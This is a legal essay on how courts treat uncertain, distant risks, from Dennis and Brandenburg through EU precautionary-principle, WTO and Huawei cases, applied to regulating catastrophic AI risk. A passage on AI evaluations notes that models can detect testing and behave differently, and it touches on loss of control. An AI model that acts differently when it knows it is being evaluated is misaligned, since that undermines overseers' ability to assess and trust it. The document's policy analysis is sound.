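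*Dennis v. United States* (1951) concerned eleven leaders of the American Communist Party, convicted of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Nobody thought that a revolution was about to begin. In the appeals court, Judge Learned Hand had asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction on speech. Four Supreme Court justices adopted his formula, and the Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. If *P* is the probability of the harm, *L* its size and *B* the burden of preventing it, the state may act when

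*P* × *L* > *B*.

Hand had used the same inequality in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. The inequality has no term for timing, so a revolution in twenty years counts as much as one next week if it is equally probable.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court replaced the formula and reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" against the government. Since then, states have been able to punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In 1973 the Court applied this test to a protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later, and held that illegal action at "some indefinite future time" was not imminent.

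The opinion in *Brandenburg* cited *Dennis* without explaining what was wrong with it, but other judges and later critics have. The violent overthrow of the government is such a large *L* that even a tiny *P* satisfies the formula, and no court had a way to measure *P*. Justice Robert Jackson, who voted to uphold the *Dennis* convictions, warned that judges would have to appraise world events that baffled foreign ministries. The evidence consisted largely of the books the defendants taught and the organisation they had built. In practice, the formula let the government imprison people for advocating an idea because of what might happen if enough people eventually acted on it.

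Courts still use Hand's test where the harm is easier to predict. In 1976 the Supreme Court used his words to strike down an order that barred the press from reporting a murder suspect's confession. A judge can reasonably guess how publicity will affect one jury and look for other ways to protect the trial.

### A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, which amounts to an expected 100 deaths a year. A court applying a test like the one in *Dennis* can weigh that figure against the cost of a restriction. US regulators have valued preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which would put the risk at about $1.3 billion a year. A safety rule that halved the risk for $200 million a year would pass easily, but a ban that eliminated it for $50 billion a year would fail.

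A strict imminence test would give no weight to a 0.01% annual risk of catastrophe. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe over a century is about 1%, and it would take roughly 6,900 years to reach an even chance. Arguing that disaster could strike at any time, as the UK did about terrorism, would not help the government much. The British government had evidence that people were planning attacks and was mainly unsure of the date, whereas here the chance of a catastrophe tomorrow is about one in 3.65 million.

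Ignoring the risk is hard to defend if the figure is right, since any regulator would close a factory that killed 100 people a year. But with no past AI catastrophes to count, the figure would rest mostly on expert judgment. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, the expected deaths range from 10,000 a year to one, and the verdict would depend almost entirely on which expert the court believed. A strict imminence test avoids this problem by ignoring small probabilities, even when the evidence for them is good.

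### The last chance to act

Brandeis required imminence because it shows there is no time for a milder response. His reasoning suggests another reading, in which a threat is imminent when the last good opportunity to prevent it is about to pass, even if the harm is years away. Legal scholars have developed this reading mainly for self-defence. In a familiar hypothetical, a kidnapper plans to kill his prisoner in a week and tells him so, but the prisoner's only chance to break free by force comes on the first day. Few people would say he must wait until the seventh. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, has made a similar argument for states that face an armed attack.

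The argument is strong when a developer is about to do something irreversible. If a company plans to publish a model's weights on Friday, the government has to act before Friday to stop copies from spreading, even if the first attack using them wouldn't come for five years.

Critics object that this reading could justify almost anything. In a 2011 white paper, the US Justice Department defended killing American citizens abroad who were senior al-Qaeda leaders. It argued that a threat could be "imminent" without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future, and that officials should consider the relevant window of opportunity to act. Critics replied that this left the word with little of its ordinary meaning. Such claims would be even easier to make about AI, because any training run, chip sale or published paper might turn out to have been the last chance to prevent a disaster,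 and nobody could prove otherwise at the time.

The objection succeeds against the last-chance argument on its own, but the kidnapping case differs from those claims because the prisoner already knows that the kidnapper intends to kill him, so he only has to decide when to act. Similarly, a government can use the last-chance argument to decide when to respond to a danger it has established, but not as evidence that the danger exists. It would still have to show that Friday's model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

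The government would also have to show that a milder measure would not preserve its ability to act later. A sixty-day delay while officials test the model would keep the chance to stop the release, and would be much easier to defend than a permanent ban. Judges reason similarly when they order a temporary halt to prevent irreparable harm. If the tests are inconclusive, however, the same argument will support another sixty days, and a temporary order could last as long as the French data-retention orders.

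## How much evidence does the precautionary principle require?

The precautionary principle, unlike a test of imminence, does not require the harm to be close in time. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a 1992 UN statement on the environment. Under Principle 15, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment and do not define it, so EU judges have had to work out what it requires. They also apply it to human health.

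EU judges ruled in 2002, in a case about antibiotics in animal feed, that the precautionary principle does not let a government restrict something just because it might conceivably be dangerous.

### The antibiotics case

For many years farmers added low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Many scientists warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant to the drugs and pass the resistance on to people, so that related medicines would stop working. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, banned four of these additives, although nobody had proved the link to resistance in humans. Two makers of the banned additives sued: Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, which made bacitracin zinc.

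Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that the evidence against virginiamycin was mixed. A Danish laboratory had warned about resistance but conceded that there was no "acute threat", since Danish doctors did not yet use that family of antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. A week later, Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people. The committee replied that the experiment added nothing new, but the Council went ahead with the ban.

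The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, ruled against both companies on the same day and gave the same reasoning in *Pfizer Animal Health* and *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002).

An authority must first have experts assess the risk. Their advice has to meet standards of "excellence, independence and transparency" and use the best available data and the latest international research. The assessment does not have to be complete, because a full one can take years and the principle would be useless if authorities had to wait for it.

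The assessment must show more than a hypothetical risk, which the court described as one based on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk, but they need not prove it conclusively. The court pointed out that nobody can prove that an additive will never cause harm. If conjecture were enough, a government could ban every additive on the market.

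The acceptable level of risk is a political decision. The authority chooses the probability and seriousness of harm that society should not have to accept, and it may consider whether the harm would be delayed or irreversible. Judges intervene only if the authority makes a manifest error, misuses its powers or clearly exceeds its discretion. The AI system in the earlier example has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. EU legislators could decide that this risk was unacceptable without showing that a catastrophe was likely or near, but they would need scientific support for the claim that the risk existed.

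Finally, the authority chooses a measure, which must be proportionate and open to revision. The Council called its ban interim and open to reconsideration after further research. The EU later widened the ban instead, and since 2006 it has prohibited all use of antibiotics to promote growth.

Pfizer's best argument was that the EU's own scientific committee had advised against the ban. The court replied that the committee only advises, because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks society should run. But an institution that rejects such advice must give reasons whose scientific level is "at least commensurate" with that of the advice. The Council had done so, relying partly on data in the committee's own opinion. The committee's dismissal of the rat experiment carried little weight because the committee had given no reasons for it. Resistance is also almost impossible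 to reverse once it spreads, which helped the Council's case.

The committee had never given an opinion on bacitracin zinc. The institutions could still rely on what they knew about other antibiotics of the same class, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). A regulator with good evidence about several AI models might likewise restrict a similar one without a separate study, but would have to explain why the models were alike in the relevant way.

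### The Commission's guidelines

The court largely followed guidelines in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Officials should invoke the principle only after they have identified a possible harm and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, has left the risk uncertain. They should not use a lack of proof of cause and effect, or the lack of a probability estimate, to justify inaction. They should also consider a minority scientific view if other scientists recognise its supporters as credible.

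Under the guidelines, a precautionary response can be funding research, warning the public or deciding to do nothing, so officials don't have to ban whatever they are unsure about. Before adopting any measure, they should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. The measure should treat comparable products alike and be consistent with earlier ones.

The Commission was much more flexible about timing than the courts that require a present or imminent threat. It reasoned that harm appearing ten or twenty years after exposure can only be prevented at the time of exposure. This reasoning resembles the last-chance argument about publishing a model's weights, and the Commission likewise wanted evidence of the danger first.

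The precautionary principle does not automatically reverse the burden of proof. Legislators have reversed it for medicines, pesticides and food additives, whose producers must demonstrate safety before selling them. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations have to show the danger. An authority can put the burden on a producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule.

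### Evidence that fell short

In *Commission v Denmark* (2003), the CJEU considered a Danish rule that banned foods with added vitamins or minerals unless the addition met a nutritional need in the Danish population. The rule applied even to foods lawfully sold elsewhere in the EU. Too much of some vitamins is certainly harmful, and the CJEU accepted that Denmark could require approval in advance and act while the science was uncertain. Denmark lost because it applied the ban to every vitamin and mineral without separating the risky additions from the others. The Danish category included substances with quite different risks, whereas in the antibiotics case research connected the members of the class.

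*Monsanto Agricoltura Italia*, decided the same month, concerned foods made from genetically modified maize. Italy had suspended their sale after finding traces of modified protein in them, although its own health institute saw no evidence of danger. Dąbrowska's *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market* describes the ruling as the first in which the CJEU directly invoked the principle in relation to a member state's power to impose a provisional ban. The court held that a state does not need to resolve the scientific uncertainty but does need specific evidence, from a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allow, that the ban is necessary. The traces alone did not show that the foods were unsafe, and the CJEU left the Italian court to apply the test. Similarly, a regulator who found that an AI model could correctly answer many virology questions would still have to connect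 that ability to a harm.

### Evidence that was enough

The CJEU was more lenient in *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda* (2010). The EU had approved fenarimol, a fungicide, for only 18 months and a handful of crops. The scientific assessment had been positive and the Commission had at first proposed approval without restrictions, according to the UN legal database InforMEA. But some doubt remained about whether fenarimol interfered with hormones, and scientists were still developing international tests for that effect. The CJEU upheld the restrictions. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* criticizes the judges for never examining whether the Commission had done its analysis properly. The criticism is strong, because the ruling makes it hard to tell which errors would have been serious enough to matter.

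The case against three neonicotinoid insecticides was much better documented. In March 2012 two studies in *Science* reported that ordinary levels of two of the chemicals could considerably affect the survival of bee colonies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first called for more research, then reported in January 2013, after a fuller review, that several uses posed a "high acute risk" to bees, for example through dust from sowing treated maize seed. It also listed many gaps in the data, including on the long-term survival of colonies. The restrictions that followed four months later covered around 100 crops but exempted greenhouses, according to the CJEU's *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021).

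Bayer and another producer, Syngenta, challenged the restrictions. The Commission bore the burden of proof because it was changing approvals it had already granted. According to the CJEU's press release on the first ruling, the Commission met that burden by showing that the insecticides no longer satisfied the approval criteria, which legislators had made considerably stricter. It therefore did not have to prove that bee colonies would collapse. Agence Europe's *Commission's decision to restrict use of three bee-killing neonicotinoid pesticides was justified* reports that Bayer also lost its appeal.

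### A mistake about dust

The titanium dioxide litigation shows how an authority can lose even when judges defer to it on the science. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys. In 2019 the Commission classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. Manufacturers and users challenged the classification, although it led to a warning label rather than a ban.

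The classification depended heavily on one study, in which rats had inhaled the dust. The EU's Committee for Risk Assessment had to check that the dose had not overloaded the rats' lungs, because tumours caused by overloading would be weaker evidence about the substance. For this calculation, the committee used the standard density of single particles, although it knew that the particles clump together. Clumps have gaps and are less dense, so the same weight of dust fills more of the lung.

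The General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide in 2022. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the CJEU to reverse that decision because courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". The CJEU upheld the annulment. According to its *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was suitable, but was right that the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account. The committee's opinion did not show that it had considered clumping when it chose the density, and the court found that scientific uncertainty did not excuse it from doing so (quoted in Kila, *Titanium Dioxide*, 2025).

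Kila, a lawyer at a firm that advises on EU regulation, welcomes the judgment as a reaffirmation of the courts' power to review regulators. Bailleux thinks it shows that the judges were reluctant to examine the science for manifest errors. The two readings are compatible, because the judges insisted that the experts show how they had reached their answer but avoided deciding the scientific question themselves. The judgment therefore doesn't establish whether the dust is safe.

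### Uncertain evidence and insufficient evidence

World Trade Organization (WTO) law has a similar rule in the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS). The agreement covers food safety and the diseases and pests of animals and plants, so it would not govern a ban on AI models, but WTO judges have thought harder than most about what counts as too little evidence. Normally a country must base measures in these areas on a risk assessment, but Article 5.7 makes an exception where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". The country may then act provisionally on the information available, but it must seek more and review the measure within a reasonable time. Under the Commission's guidelines, how long a measure remains provisional depends on the progress of knowledge rather than on a fixed date.

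In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The WTO's Appellate Body held that a risk assessment does not have to quantify the risk or show that it exceeds a minimum level. A government may rely on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists, especially when lives are at stake. It may also consider how people actually behave, including farmers who misuse hormones, because the relevant risk is the one in the world "where people live and work and die".

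The EU still lost. It had not claimed that its ban was provisional, so it could not rely on Article 5.7, and its studies did not support the ban. One expert, George Lucier, had estimated that hormones in meat would cause breast cancer in one of every million women. The Appellate Body did not object to the size of the risk, but Lucier had not based his estimate on research into hormone residues in meat. The Appellate Body would not let one such opinion outweigh studies that contradicted it. A respected AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would also be asked where the figure came from.

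In *Japan–Apples* (2003), the Appellate Body distinguished insufficient evidence from uncertainty. Japan feared fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, and accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards that had a 500-metre buffer zone and passed three inspections a year. It argued that some uncertainty remained about how the disease spreads. The Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Scientists had studied fire blight for about two centuries, and their research indicated that mature, healthy-looking apples were very unlikely to carry it. Japan could not use the remaining uncertainty to set that research aside. In 2008 the Appellate Body added that new findings can make previously sufficient evidence insufficient.

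By that standard, the evidence on loss of control over AI is probably insufficient today, because nobody can yet make an adequate assessment of the risk. This argument would weaken if years of good research found little danger, even if some experts were still worried.

### Precaution beside the public-security test

The EU's two tests differ on most of the points that would matter in a dispute over AI.

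| | Public-security test | Precautionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The state | Usually the authority; the producer where a law requires approval before sale |
| Timing | A present threat in cases about people; some room for future dangers in cases about products | The harm may be distant or delayed |
| Type of evidence | Facts showing a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society | A scientific risk assessment, possibly incomplete, that supports more than a hypothetical risk |
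| Duration | As long as the threat justifies the measure; an EU citizen barred from a country can ask it to reconsider after three years at most | Until better evidence resolves the uncertainty, with reviews along the way |

The last row favours governments more than it may seem to. Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* notes that an authority cannot require proof that no risk exists before lifting a precautionary measure, because nobody could provide that proof. Even so, a measure can last for decades if the research stays inconclusive.

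The test depends partly on which interest a government invokes. Like Hungary in the gravel case, Denmark was a member state restricting trade, but it relied on the treaty exception for human health instead of public security. The CJEU therefore did not ask whether vitamins threatened a fundamental interest of society. If France wanted to ban AI models that could help someone make a virus, it might prefer to call the ban a health measure. It is unclear whether the CJEU would accept that description when the feared harm is a deliberate attack. The AI Act also now leaves member states little room for such bans.

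### Must states regulate AI?

So far, precaution has permitted states to act. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that it obliges them to act against the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life in human-rights treaties, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They accept that experts disagree about the probability of extinction and that most of those who warn of it do not say the probability is high. But they think the possible harm is so large that uncertainty cannot justify inaction.

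Each half of the argument has some legal support. In its guidelines, the Commission calls precaution a "full-fledged and general principle of international law". The Court of First Instance held in *Artegodan* (2002), a case about slimming drugs, that EU law requires authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks to health and safety. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change, much of whose harm is decades away.

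The international status of the principle is less settled than the Commission claimed. The Appellate Body declined to decide the question in *EC–Hormones*, and in 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a "trend" towards making precaution binding on all states. The Rio Declaration is also narrowly worded. It stops governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay, but only for cost-effective measures to protect the environment, and it does not create a duty to act on every uncertain danger.

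The evidence is the larger problem. Druzin and colleagues write that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero", but the EU courts have refused to treat zero risk as the goal. In the Swiss case, the judges could rely on decades of work by the UN's climate panel and a broad scientific consensus. For AI, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war. The survey is a good reason for a government to commission a risk assessment, but a court that followed the antibiotics ruling would not accept it as a substitute for that assessment. The argument therefore supports a duty to investigate more convincingly than a duty to impose any particular restriction.

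### Sunstein's objection and his alternative

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, does not object to the weak form of precaution in the Rio Declaration. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he criticizes the strong form, which calls for regulation whenever an activity might cause harm and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out. He argues that regulation can cause harm too. If a country gives up nuclear power, it may burn more coal, and if a regulator delays a drug to check its safety, patients who needed it may die. Applied consistently, strong precaution would forbid both using nuclear power and giving it up. Sunstein thinks the strong form appears to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, often because a recent disaster has made one kind easy to imagine.

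The objection applies to AI. A ban on models that can find software flaws would hinder both attackers and the defenders who use the same models to fix those flaws. A long delay could postpone medical discoveries or leave AI development to countries with weaker rules. These effects are also uncertain, so a government that demanded proof of them but accepted speculation about catastrophe would be deciding in advance to restrict AI.

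EU law partly meets this objection, because the Commission's guidelines require officials to compare the costs of acting and of not acting. In 2018, the General Court upheld the restrictions on neonicotinoids but, on the same day, annulled most of those on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the effects of restricting it. Officials must consider the costs but do not have to calculate every one. However, EU courts give health more weight than economic interests in this comparison.

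Sunstein also proposes an anti-catastrophe principle, under which governments should take special care where the worst outcome is disastrous and nobody can assign it a probability. The idea comes from *maximin*, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Suppose a safety rule for AI would cost $10 billion and would remove some chance of an accident that kills a million people. At $13 million a life, the accident would cost $13 trillion, so the safety rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test only if the chance is above roughly 1 in 1,300, whereas a government following maximin would adopt it however small the chance is.

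A government that followed maximin in every case would spend without limit on remote threats. Sunstein therefore reserves the principle for cases where the probability is truly unknown, and wants governments to choose cost-effective precautions and check that these do not create new catastrophic risks. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a similar rule and adds that the feared outcome must be realistic, a condition similar to the EU's exclusion of hypothetical risk.

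It is hard to decide when a probability is truly unknown. If credible estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ widely, someone who averages them will do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while someone who distrusts them all will use maximin. Sunstein's principle doesn't settle which is right, but it is most useful for cheap precautions that make sense on either view, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents.

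### Can an AI evaluation serve as a risk assessment?

Most of the EU's precaution cases concern chemicals, feed or food, and the Commission's guidelines divide a risk assessment into four parts that suit such cases. Assessors identify a hazard, determine how severe its effects are and at what dose, estimate how many people will be exposed and how much, and combine the results into a description of the risk. AI evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, fit parts of this scheme well.

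For biological weapons, the hazard is that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. An evaluator can test for this by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. Exposure depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and whether the developer has published the weights. Nothing in AI corresponds closely to a dose, because harm doesn't rise in a known way with each extra point on a test. But the guidelines say the lack of a measurable relationship between dose and response should not justify inaction. *EC–Hormones* also allows an assessment to include deliberate misuse.

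Toxicologists also reason from one setting to another, as the Danish scientists did from rats to hospital patients, but they can correct for differences in body weight and add a safety margin. AI evaluators have no established margin for the difference between a test and real-world use. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem toxicologists do not have with rats.

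A company or campaign group could most easily object that the evidence lacks independence, because developers run many of the tests themselves and choose what to publish. This objection can be answered. Pesticide producers also supply the studies on their own products, which EFSA then evaluates, and a government institute could do the same for AI if developers had to hand over full results. Transparency is harder to achieve, since publishing the details of an AI test on biological weapons could help someone build one.

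Loss of control fits the scheme least well. The hazard lies partly in systems that nobody has built, so evaluators can test for only some of the abilities and tendencies that loss of control would require. A regulator could reasonably compare such a test with the rat experiment, which demonstrated one link in a causal chain, while the rest had to be inferred. The antibiotics ban was upheld on evidence of that kind, but other studies supported the remaining links, and everyone agreed that resistant bacteria could kill people. Determining how much of the chain AI researchers have established requires examining the test results.

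A regulator that relied on an evaluation should also expect the objection that succeeded against the classification of titanium dioxide. If its experts knew that the model might have recognised the test, their report would have to explain how they had accounted for that possibility.

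## How does proportionality review handle uncertain security risks?

Proportionality review examines whether a government's response to a danger is too harsh, so a government can still lose in court even with good evidence of the danger. German courts developed this review to control the police, and the CJEU now applies it to most national measures that restrict a right under EU law. According to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*, a measure must be suitable, necessary and not excessive. Closing the corroded bridge is suitable if it keeps people off a structure that may fall. It is necessary if no milder step, such as banning lorries, would protect them equally well. It is excessive if it does far more harm than the danger justifies, for instance by cutting a town off from its only hospital.

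### Predictions at each step

To show that a measure is suitable, a state has to predict that it will work. Scotland based its minimum price for alcohol on a computer model that predicted how much the policy would reduce purchases by heavy drinkers. When whisky producers challenged the law under EU trade rules, the CJEU held in 2015 that the national court could take scientific uncertainty about its effects into account. The UK Supreme Court upheld the law two years later, partly because the scheme would expire after six years unless the Scottish Parliament agreed to continue it.

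At the necessity step, the state has to compare its measure with milder ones it may never have tried. The state bears the burden of proof, but the CJEU limited that burden in a 2009 case about an Italian ban on motorcycles towing trailers. Italy did not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would make the roads equally safe. It could also prefer a simple rule that drivers would understand and police could enforce.

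At the necessity step, a milder measure rules out a harsher one only if it would achieve the state's aim equally well, so the result depends heavily on how the state defines that aim. Many measures will reduce a risk, but often only a ban will eliminate it. If a state could always choose elimination as its aim, it would always pass this step.

The probability of harm matters most directly when courts weigh the harm against the burden of preventing it. A one-in-ten chance that the bridge will fall justifies a longer detour than a one-in-a-million chance. Judges rarely put numbers on this balance, and the CJEU often merges balancing with the necessity step. The CJEU is also more lenient with the EU's own legislation, which it usually strikes down as disproportionate only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate.

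### Estonia and Huawei

Disputes over equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, have tested all three steps against a danger that is hard to measure. Governments fear that China could use the equipment to spy on or disable their networks.

Elisa Eesti, one of Estonia's three nationwide mobile operators, used Ericsson and Nokia equipment in the core of its network and Huawei equipment in the base stations that connect phones to it. Estonian law requires operators to obtain permission for their equipment, and officials judge suppliers by 12 criteria. Just Security describes four: whether the supplier's home country disregards democracy and human rights, whether it behaves aggressively in cyberspace, whether it has carried out cyberattacks on EU states, and whether it can control the company without restraint from an independent court. In 2022 officials classified Huawei as a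 high-risk supplier. They let Elisa keep the Huawei equipment until the end of 2025 for 5G and until the end of 2029 for older networks. Elisa sued, arguing that the officials had not shown that a risk existed, how likely it was or what damage it could do.

The court in Tallinn referred the case to the CJEU, and Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta gave her opinion on 19 March 2026. In her view, member states may in principle exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a risk to national security. But she said they may not act on "a general suspicion" and must assess how the operator will use the equipment and what risks that use creates, according to the CJEU's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026). The opinion does not bind the CJEU, which may disagree with her, as it did over titanium dioxide. In *EU Court To Clarify EU Boundaries On National Security Measures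 Following Elisa* (2026), Jones Day expected a judgment before the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December.

Ćapeta rejected the argument that national security took the case outside EU law, partly because the EU's telecoms code requires member states to keep networks secure. She also classified the permission requirement as a restriction on the freedom to provide a network, not just a condition of providing one. Covington's *CJEU Advocate General Indicates That Communications Network Operators Can Lawfully Be Required* (2026) explains that courts examine conditions less closely, so treating the requirement as a condition would have made it much easier for states to restrict operators.

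Courthouse News' *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash* quotes Ćapeta's test, under which a restriction is lawful only if the risk is "genuine, present and sufficiently serious in the particular case". She applied "present", a word the CJEU usually omits in such cases, to the risk and not to the harm. A risk can therefore be present if the opportunity for sabotage exists today, even though sabotage might be years away or never happen. This reading would make it easier for a government to restrict an AI model that already has a dangerous ability, but would help much less with models that nobody has built.

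The assessment has to connect the foreign state to the particular equipment, because geopolitical concerns alone are not enough. Officials should ask whether the risks associated with the state extend to the manufacturer, whether the manufacturer's risks extend to the hardware and software at issue, and what the operator will use them for. A law that lets a government order its companies to spy would be evidence for the first connection, and the manufacturer's ability to change a base station's software remotely would be evidence for the second.

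According to MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism*, Ćapeta thought that EU courts could not assess such a risk themselves, because doing so involves complex technical, political and security judgments. National courts should instead check that the authorities have reasonably explained why the risk is genuine. The authorities may draw on non-binding EU assessments, which had already identified suppliers such as Huawei as posing a materially higher risk to 5G networks. A government that wanted to restrict an AI model could presumably use an international review of AI risks in the same way, but would still have to show how the review's findings applied to that model.

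It is unclear whether Estonia's own assessment was specific enough. Just Security notes that Estonia's main reason was that Huawei had made the equipment, not the technical features of any component. Covington reports that Ćapeta broadly approved of the detail the Estonian rules require, but she left the decision to the Estonian court. By the time of her opinion, the 5G deadline had passed and Elisa had replaced most of its network equipment with Nokia's.

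The deadlines reduced the burden on Elisa, which helps Estonia show that the measure was not excessive. But they also make it harder to believe that the risk was serious, because Estonia was prepared to let equipment it considered a national security risk run for another seven years. A government that gave an AI developer several years to withdraw a dangerous model would have the same difficulty.

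### Evidence of what a supplier could do

Ćapeta says officials may assess, for example, the type of equipment, its manufacturer and the manufacturer's home state. The examples do not include proof that the company has sabotaged a network, so it is reasonable to infer that a state can act without such proof.

Swedish courts have already accepted evidence of this kind. When Huawei challenged its exclusion from Sweden's 5G networks, the lower court gave weight to the Security Police's knowledge of threats to the country (South China Morning Post, *Huawei 5G ban is upheld by Swedish court in further blow to*). An appeal court upheld the ban in 2022, finding it fair to assume that using Huawei products in central functions of the network "can cause harm to Sweden's security" (AFP, *Huawei loses Swedish appeal over 5G ban*, 2022).

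Denmark takes a similar approach in a 2021 act, *Lov om leverandørsikkerhed i den kritiske teleinfrastruktur* (Retsinformation). The authority may consider whether a supplier is based in a country with which Denmark has no security agreement, whether that country's law can force the supplier to take part in espionage or sabotage, and whether a foreign state controls it. The authority may also consider whether the supplier has been involved in activities that harmed security, but the act does not require this.

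The Danish act also requires a greater threat for a harsher measure. The authority can block a new contract that would pose a "threat" to the security of the state. It must find a "substantial threat" to end an existing contract or to stop an operator from using equipment it already has. In either case, it may act only if less intrusive measures would not protect the state effectively. US procurement law sets a similar condition for excluding some suppliers.

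Evidence about a supplier's connections can go out of date, which was a concern in two Lithuanian cases. Lithuania excluded Autovici from a public contract for cars, and Skinest Baltija from one for railway equipment, because of alleged links with foreign entities that it considered a threat. In Skinest's case, it also relied on government decrees from 2018 that concerned earlier contracts. In a non-binding opinion of 8 September 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi accepted that states may exclude companies on such grounds, but wrote that officials must assess each case concretely and individually and give reasons that the company can challenge before a judge (*Conclusions de l'avocat général à la Cour Andrea Biondi*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Their evidence must also be recent enough to show that the threat is current and relevant to the contract. This would matter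 for AI because developers update their models so often that a year-old test may describe a product nobody uses any more.

Governments could apply this reasoning most directly to an AI developer controlled by a hostile state. It applies less well when the concern is the model itself. In the Huawei disputes, governments could name a state that might want to use the equipment against them. A test that finds a dangerous ability in a model shows only that the means to do harm exist. A government worried about misuse would also need evidence that people who want to do harm could obtain the model and get past its safeguards. If it feared loss of control, it would need evidence that the model tends to act against people's intentions.

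### Compensation

A lawful restriction can cost a company a lot of money even if the danger never materialises. Ćapeta thought that Estonia had limited how Elisa could use its property but had not taken it, since Elisa could keep using the equipment until the deadlines. The state normally owes no compensation for such a limit unless the burden is disproportionately heavy. According to MediaLaws, the national court should consider how long the company had to adapt, counting from when the government first proposed the law, and whether a prudent operator could have anticipated the risk.

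A Danish court has been more generous to TDC NET, the country's largest digital-infrastructure operator. In 2023 the Centre for Cybersecurity ordered the company to remove Huawei equipment that increased the capacity of its fibre network. On 24 June 2026 the Eastern High Court awarded it 80 million kroner (about $12 million) of the 195 million it had claimed. The court found that TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011 and in practice had to replace all of it (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). The order also applied only to TDC NET and went beyond ordinary regulation.

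The court held that the order was lawful but amounted to expropriation, according to B.T.'s *Staten fortsætter opgør mod TDC i Højesteret* (2026). The award is therefore compensation, not a penalty for wrongdoing, and does not mean that the security case was weak. The state appealed to the Supreme Court in July on the question of expropriation. Jacobsen's *Huawei-sag fortsætter* (2026) reports that TDC NET was considering its own appeal over the amount. The CJEU could agree with Ćapeta without deciding this dispute, because the Danish award rests on Denmark's constitution, and the 2021 act promises full compensation for any expropriation.

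The sums would be much larger across the EU. The European Commission has proposed a law that would let it order operators to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official* (Huang, 2026) reports an estimate of up to $46 billion for removing Chinese equipment, about three times the Commission's figure. The estimate comes from the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, whose members have an interest in a high figure.

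Compensation can make it easier to justify acting on uncertain evidence, because the public, rather than one company, then pays for a false alarm. AI developers may struggle to get compensation under Ćapeta's approach. A company that has publicly warned that its future models could be dangerous can hardly argue that a prudent business would not have expected restrictions.

### Five measures against one AI model

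In a hypothetical country outside the EU that uses the same three steps, a developer has a new model called Heron. The developer asks 80 people with no training in biology to plan how to grow a dangerous virus. Half use Heron with its safeguards turned off, and the rest have only the internet. Experts judge 24 of the 40 plans made with Heron workable, compared with 8 of the other 40. Heron therefore raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, but only for planning. Nobody enters a laboratory or tries to get past the safeguards.

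The mildest measure would require the developer to report its test results and any serious incidents. The experiment alone is almost enough to justify this. The government doesn't have to show that Heron will cause harm, because the purpose of reporting is to learn more about the risk. But it should show that it lacks the information and can keep the dangerous details secret.

Suppose the government also wants outside experts to test Heron for 60 days before its release. It needs a reason to think they would learn something the developer has not. It has a good reason here, because the developer did not test the safeguards. It would also have to show that the testers were competent and that 60 days was realistic, since a delay can be expensive in a fast-moving market.

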